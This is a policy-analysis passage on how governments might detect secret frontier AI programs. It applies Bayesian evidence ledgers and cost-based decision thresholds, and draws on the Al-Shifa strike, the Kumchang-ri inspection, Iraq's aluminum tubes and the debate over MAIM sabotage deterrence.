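An analyst can guard against one-sided evidence by keeping a ledger. Before searching, the analyst writes down each competing explanation, the signs it predicts and how likely each sign is under that explanation. The analyst then records every search, including those that find nothing, with its date, its original source and any cause it shares with earlier entries. The ledger needs to distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that was never made, because only the first is evidence.

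The table shows such a ledger for an illustrative start-up, with prior odds of 1 to 499.

| Evidence | Ratio taken alone | Ratio given the entries above |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a billion dollars | 125 | 125 |
| Hired many machine-learning engineers | 5 | 1.2 |
| Bought training data | 2 | 1 |
| No adverts for work on very large training clusters | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Sells warehouse robots to several confirmed customers | 0.25 | 0.25 |

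An analyst who recorded only the first three entries and multiplied their separate ratios would put the probability of a frontier program at 71%. But the three entries are not independent, because the money paid for the engineers and the data. Allowing for this lowers the probability to 23%. Including the two entries that count against a program lowers it further, to 2.4%.

### Why independent routes help

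New evidence is most valuable when it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the evidence the analyst already has. A false customs form does not affect satellite images, and a building that looks like a warehouse does not affect a chipmaker's sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly recommend using satellites as a first filter and other methods to corroborate the findings. They note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Sales records can show that chips are missing from the known sites, but not where they went.

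Even separate methods of estimation may use some of the same evidence. For example, some cases appeared in both of Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling.

Baker and colleagues apply the idea to treaties. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips that measure quantities such as power
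- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Suppose each of six layers has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about an innocent site. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one detects a violation is 98%, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 11%. Requiring at least two layers to agree gives an 89% chance of detection and a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, both better than a single layer. But if all six layers failed together, they would be no better than one. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has yet built and tested the full set.

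The layers share some weaknesses. The interception devices and the external sensors would both rely on small computing clusters that each side trusts. Whistleblower programs and interviews could both fail if a government used only a small, loyal and closely watched team. Keeping the team small may be hard at present, since the published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini have between 287 and 1,254 names, but Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed.

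Attempts to evade one layer of detection can also expose a program to another. A state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, whose employees might talk.

Extra layers help only if they cover the route a violator would choose. Baker and colleagues argue that a system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will exploit that part. Six ways of checking declared data centers would not catch a program in an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information only as supplements, because a determined state could evade both. An outside analyst may have little else and can use them to decide where to look, but needs a different kind of source to confirm what is there, such as chip sales records or a person with inside knowledge.

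## What a wrong flag costs and where to set the threshold

Governments often have to decide how to respond to a flag before anyone can confirm it with chip sales records or an inside source. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking a cloud provider an unnecessary question wastes an afternoon, but attacking a wrongly flagged data center could start a war.

### The decision rule

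Suppose a government is considering one particular step against a flagged site, such as an inspection. Let p be the probability that the site hosts a frontier program. If the government acts and the site is ordinary, it incurs the cost of a false alarm, C_FP. If it holds back and the site does host a program, it incurs the cost of a miss, C_FN, which is the harm that the step would have prevented. For simplicity, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then

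(1 − p) × C_FP,

and the expected cost of holding back is

p × C_FN.

Acting is cheaper when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

**p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true.

In odds, the government should act when the posterior odds exceed C_FP / C_FN. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least

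(C_FP / C_FN) / prior odds.

The earlier examples asked what it would take to reach even odds, which is the right target only when both errors cost the same.

### A ladder of responses

Each response has its own costs and so its own threshold. The table assumes that missing a frontier program costs 100 units and that each response would prevent the whole loss. The last two columns use the prior odds from the earlier examples, 1 to 499 for an AI company and 1 to 24 for a large computing site. All the numbers are illustrative.

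| Response | Cost if the target is ordinary | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed for an AI company | Likelihood ratio needed for a large site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy recent satellite images | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Ask the owner | 2 | 2% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Inspect | 10 | 9% | 50 | 2.4 |
| Impose sanctions | 150 | 60% | 750 | 36 |
| Sabotage | 2,000 | 95% | 10,000 | 480 |

A required ratio below 1 means that the step is worth taking at every large site, flagged or not.

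The indicator in the earlier examples had a likelihood ratio of 9, so a large site that shows it has a 27% chance of hosting a frontier program. That is high enough to justify an inspection but not sanctions or sabotage. Inspecting all 66 flagged large sites would waste 480 units on the 48 ordinary ones, but ignoring all 66 would lose 1,800 units through missed programs. Sanctioning them all would waste 7,200 units to prevent the same 1,800-unit loss, and sabotaging them all would waste 96,000.

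An inspection also improves the evidence. If inspectors recognize 90% of frontier programs and wrongly report 1% of ordinary sites, a positive finding raises the probability that a site has a frontier program from 27% to 97%, and a negative one lowers it to less than 4%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the search for secret nuclear facilities as a similar two-stage process.

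A probability of 97% is above the table's threshold for sabotage, but the rule compares each step only with doing nothing. If sanctions alone would prevent 80 of the 100 units of harm, sabotage would prevent only 20 more, and it would do 1,850 more units of harm than sanctions if the site is ordinary. The threshold for preferring sabotage to sanctions would then be about 99%.

The rule also depends on a sound probability estimate. Double-counting evidence and ignoring contrary signs raised the estimate for the start-up in the earlier ledger from 2.4% to 71%. Under the thresholds in the table, 71% would justify sanctions, while 2.4% would justify only a question.

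### A factory in Sudan and tunnels in North Korea

In August 1998, the US government was dealing with doubtful flags on two sites. It destroyed one with missiles and sent inspectors to the other.

Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August, and officials were looking for targets connected with its leader, Osama bin Laden. One candidate was Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, the main evidence was a CIA report that soil from near the plant had tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve gas VX.

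The innocent explanation was that Al-Shifa made medicines. Its owners later sued, and their complaint, as summarized in the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), said the plant made more than half of the pharmaceuticals used in Sudan. But making medicines would not explain the EMPTA in the soil sample. The CIA concluded that only VX production could account for so much of it, according to The New York Review of Books. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet relaying a New York Times report, wrote that the agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty disagreed with American officials and thought EMPTA had legitimate commercial uses. Outsiders could not check the test because the government released few details, as Rouhi (1999) pointed out in *Analytical credibility*.

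Officials also seem to have counted the soil sample twice. After President Clinton asked whether the plant was the wrong target, Clarke and McCarthy (2000) sent him a draft memo defending the strike, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*. Their reasons included the sample and the intelligence agencies' judgment that the plant belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which oversaw chemical weapons. But they acknowledged that the agencies had based that judgment partly on the sample. Senior State Department officials likewise believed they had independent confirmation of bin Laden's access to VX, but the 9/11 Commission thinks they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report.

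Mary McCarthy, who co-wrote the memo, had been more cautious before the strike, warning Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, that the government needed "much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. Berger told the 9/11 Commission he worried that the United States might spare the plant and terrorists might use nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. In terms of the decision rule, he treated a miss as very harmful. His concern is reasonable, but it supports a strike only to the extent that destroying the plant would have prevented such an attack. Clinton did weigh the harm of a false alarm at another possible target, a tannery, and removed it from the list because a strike would have killed uninvolved people without hurting bin Laden much.

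The US Navy fired its missiles at Al-Shifa on 20 August. Officials continued to defend the decision, and Clarke and McCarthy called the information behind it "incomplete, but persuasive". The 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule on whether the strike was a mistake because it regarded that as a question for the president and Congress. The New York Review of Books suggests, based on an informant's later testimony, that the real target may have been another compound a few miles away. Al-Shifa is therefore probably a false positive, but nobody has officially settled the matter.

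Three days before the strike, the New York Times reported that thousands of North Koreans were digging into a mountainside near the Yongbyon nuclear center. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Underground Construction* notes that the Pentagon's denial of the story received little attention. The site was at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri). According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, satellite images from 1989 had shown tunnels and pipelines there, and the military crew that built Yongbyon was doing the work. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor, and nearby dams could have supplied cooling water.

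North Korea's explanations were not very consistent. It first said it stored food in the tunnels, according to NTI, which relies on South Korean press reports. North Korea also said the site served national security but not nuclear purposes, according to the Arms Control Association. An underground military base would have explained the tunnels, power lines and guards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* reports that a South Korean opposition lawmaker nevertheless asserted that the engineers, wiring and dam proved the site was nuclear.

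When the United States negotiated for access, North Korea demanded $300 million but eventually dropped the demand. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea received help with growing potatoes instead. The United States also continued to send food, which it described as purely humanitarian. According to NTI, North Korea received about $300 million worth of food from various organizations after the visit.

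Fourteen Americans measured and filmed the North Korean tunnels over three days in May 1999, according to the US State Department's *Report on the US Visit to the Site at Kumchang-ni* (1999). They found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the site contained no reactor or plutonium extraction plant and was poorly suited to either, although North Korea could convert it with substantial changes. The State Department's *Second Kumchang-Ni Site Visit Completed* (2000) reported that the tunnels were still empty a year later.

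North Korea's official news agency declared that the empty tunnel had embarrassed the United States, according to the Acronym Institute. But a government can recover from an embarrassing inspection much more easily than from a mistaken attack. The United States also had more time at Kumchang-ri. Berger feared a nerve-gas attack within weeks, whereas the South Korean lawmaker expected the supposed nuclear plant to start operating in four to six years. The time available at a suspected AI site probably falls in between, since the largest data centers take up to two years to build and a frontier training run lasts months.

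### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into intelligence on Iraq's weapons, explains how they misread the purchase. The tubes could serve as rotors in centrifuges that enrich uranium for bombs, or as the bodies of 81-millimeter rockets. Iraq had declared such rockets to international inspectors in 1996, and their tubes were of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions.

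The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were for rockets. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), roughly ten agencies voted on a joint position in October 2002, with one vote each, and the CIA's side won.

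All the agencies agreed that Iraq could build centrifuges from the tubes, so the purchase was consistent with a nuclear program. But they also needed to ask how well it fitted the alternative, that the tubes were for rockets. The tubes suited Iraq's rockets perfectly and centrifuges badly. The Department of Energy estimated that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run.

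The Army's experts on conventional weapons judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets, but their rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. A CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, an easy check that could have helped. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

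Analysts also treated evidence for the innocent explanation as evidence of deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". If Iraq's statement made it more likely that the tubes were for centrifuges, its silence should have made that less likely, but it seems unlikely that the CIA would have drawn that conclusion.

Other dual-use signs were misleading too. Iraq was trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, and had brought some of its former nuclear scientists back together. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on these other signs and on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium.

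International inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence the tubes were for anything but rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that rockets best explained the tubes and that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

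The innocent explanation still had gaps. Iraq had previously built rockets from less precisely made tubes, so it was unclear why it now demanded such strict specifications. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this partly to engineers who feared their superiors and wanted to appear effective. Outsiders could hardly have guessed that. An analyst who rejects every innocent explanation that has gaps will therefore reject some true ones.

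### Programs that inspectors missed

An earlier miss contributed to the error over the tubes. After the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. By 2002, analysts were worried about being surprised again, and the WMD Commission found that this was partly why they discounted the rocket explanation.

Baker cites a count of seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred them from acquiring any. The IAEA's standard inspections exposed a serious discrepancy in only one of them, North Korea, which had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea. Iraq ran part of its program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

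One detection in seven is a very low sensitivity, but the IAEA designed these inspections to check declared facilities. The diplomats who negotiated them expected national intelligence agencies to find secret ones. The IAEA later gained broader powers under the Additional Protocol, which many countries have accepted since the late 1990s. Baker knows of no major failure where it applies but considers it nearly untested against secret weapons programs.

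Six missed programs and three false alarms do not show which error is more common. Baker looked systematically for missed programs, but the false alarms are just well-known cases. Many others probably ended with a phone call or a routine visit.

The known misses also did less harm than they might have, because each secret program was discovered, or abandoned by its government, before it produced a weapon. A secret AI program might leave less time for discovery, because its owner could copy and use the model as soon as training finished.

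### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring dangerous AI projects with the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to building it, which should discourage governments from trying. Attacks could range from covert interference to missile strikes on data centers.

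Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot see each other's AI projects clearly enough for deterrence to work. He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and order sabotage, and China retaliates. He also considers the opposite error, in which the United States watches chips and data centers but misses a new model architecture.

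Arnold warns that a frightened government may attack instead of waiting for better information, because it regards a miss as a threat to its existence. Under the decision rule, if a miss were 1,000 times as harmful as a mistaken attack, the threshold would be 0.1%. In the earlier example, 4% of large computing sites hosted frontier programs, which is above that threshold, so a government would have reason to attack all 500 sites with no evidence about any of them. This reasoning wrongly assumes that a mistaken attack would do comparatively little harm. If it could start a war as terrible as the outcome it was supposed to prevent, the threshold would be 50%, which a flag based on hiring or power alone is unlikely to reach.

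Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the danger Arnold describes exists in any race to superintelligence. Governments would spy on their rivals and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, agreed inspections, clearer warnings and a gradual escalation of sabotage would make a mistaken attack less likely than it is now. They also propose a specific red line, a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They think getting from there to superintelligence would take months or years, which would give rivals time to respond.

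Inspections and gradual steps would probably reduce mistakes, for the reasons given in the ladder of responses. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not explain how a rival would recognize that red line from outside. A rival cannot tell a fleet of AI researchers from a customer-service chatbot by chip counts and power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a rival that protects its projects against sabotage and refuses to negotiate would confirm its "belligerent intentions". Protection, at least, is another dual-use indicator, since any company with valuable models has reason to guard its data centers against thieves and hackers.

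The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a workable red line must be clear, observable and impossible to get around. Fully automated AI research fails this test because developers hand their research over to AI gradually, and no single step clearly crosses the line. The paper also argues that the MAIM proposal is circular. Governments are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but they cannot make a credible threat until they can tell whether a rival has crossed the line.

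MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. This would reduce disputes about the facts, since large data centers are fairly easy to find. But many of those data centers serve ordinary customers, and an early threshold would restrict those facilities too. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

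MIRI's doubts about whether sabotage works also raise the threshold, because the harm counted against a miss should include only what acting would have prevented. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams slowed each other's AI projects but never stopped them. If sabotage prevented a fifth of the harm in the ladder example, the probability needed to justify it would rise from 95% to 99%.

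Nuclear deterrence had a clearer signal than the Modern War Institute expects from the arrival of superintelligence. After the first Soviet nuclear test, the institute recounts, aircraft carrying special paper filters collected radioactive particles, and some American officials still doubted that the test had taken place.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Technical evidence cannot settle how serious each error is. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, War on the Rocks, 2026) illustrates this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty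 they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley expects AI inspections to face a worse version of the same problem. Inspectors checking the size of a training run could also learn how a company organizes its work, or where a country's military computing is done. A government that fears this will limit their access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival will then demand more access, and the fear of spying will grow.

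People who see a missed program as potentially catastrophic have reason to accept many false alarms. In a 2023 Time article that MIRI quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing a moratorium on frontier AI development should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He did not say how certain they should be before striking. Seferis and Fist also accept more false alarms, but they would respond with an inspection.

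Others worry more about false alarms. Arnold thinks one could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Too many could also exhaust the inspectors. Baker reports that, for 2021, the IAEA had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the broader inspection agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The backlog was about the same size before the pandemic. This suggests that even an established inspectorate would struggle with hundreds of extra flags, although an unfinished evaluation is not a false alarm. Baker adds that reducing false alarms would probably make governments take the remaining alarms more seriously.

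The table shows the ladder's thresholds recalculated for both groups. One column gives a miss ten times the weight, and the other gives false alarms five times the weight. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Response | Original costs | Costlier misses | Costlier false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 2% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Inspect | 9% | 1% | 33% |
| Impose sanctions | 60% | 13% | 88% |
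| Sabotage | 95% | 67% | 99% |

The flagged site has a 27% chance of hosting a frontier program. Someone who fears misses would impose sanctions, while someone who fears false alarms would not inspect it. Both would ask the owner what the site is for, and neither would sabotage it. A 27% chance would justify sabotage only if a miss were more than 53 times as harmful as originally assumed.

Governments can also narrow the disagreement by making inspections less harmful. Daley recommends developing methods that show whether a site is following the rules while revealing as little else as possible, and testing them jointly before negotiations begin. If such methods cut the harm of a needless inspection from 10 units to 2, the original threshold would fall from 9% to 2%. Even if false alarms were five times as harmful, the threshold would fall from 33% to 9%, and both groups would inspect the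 site.
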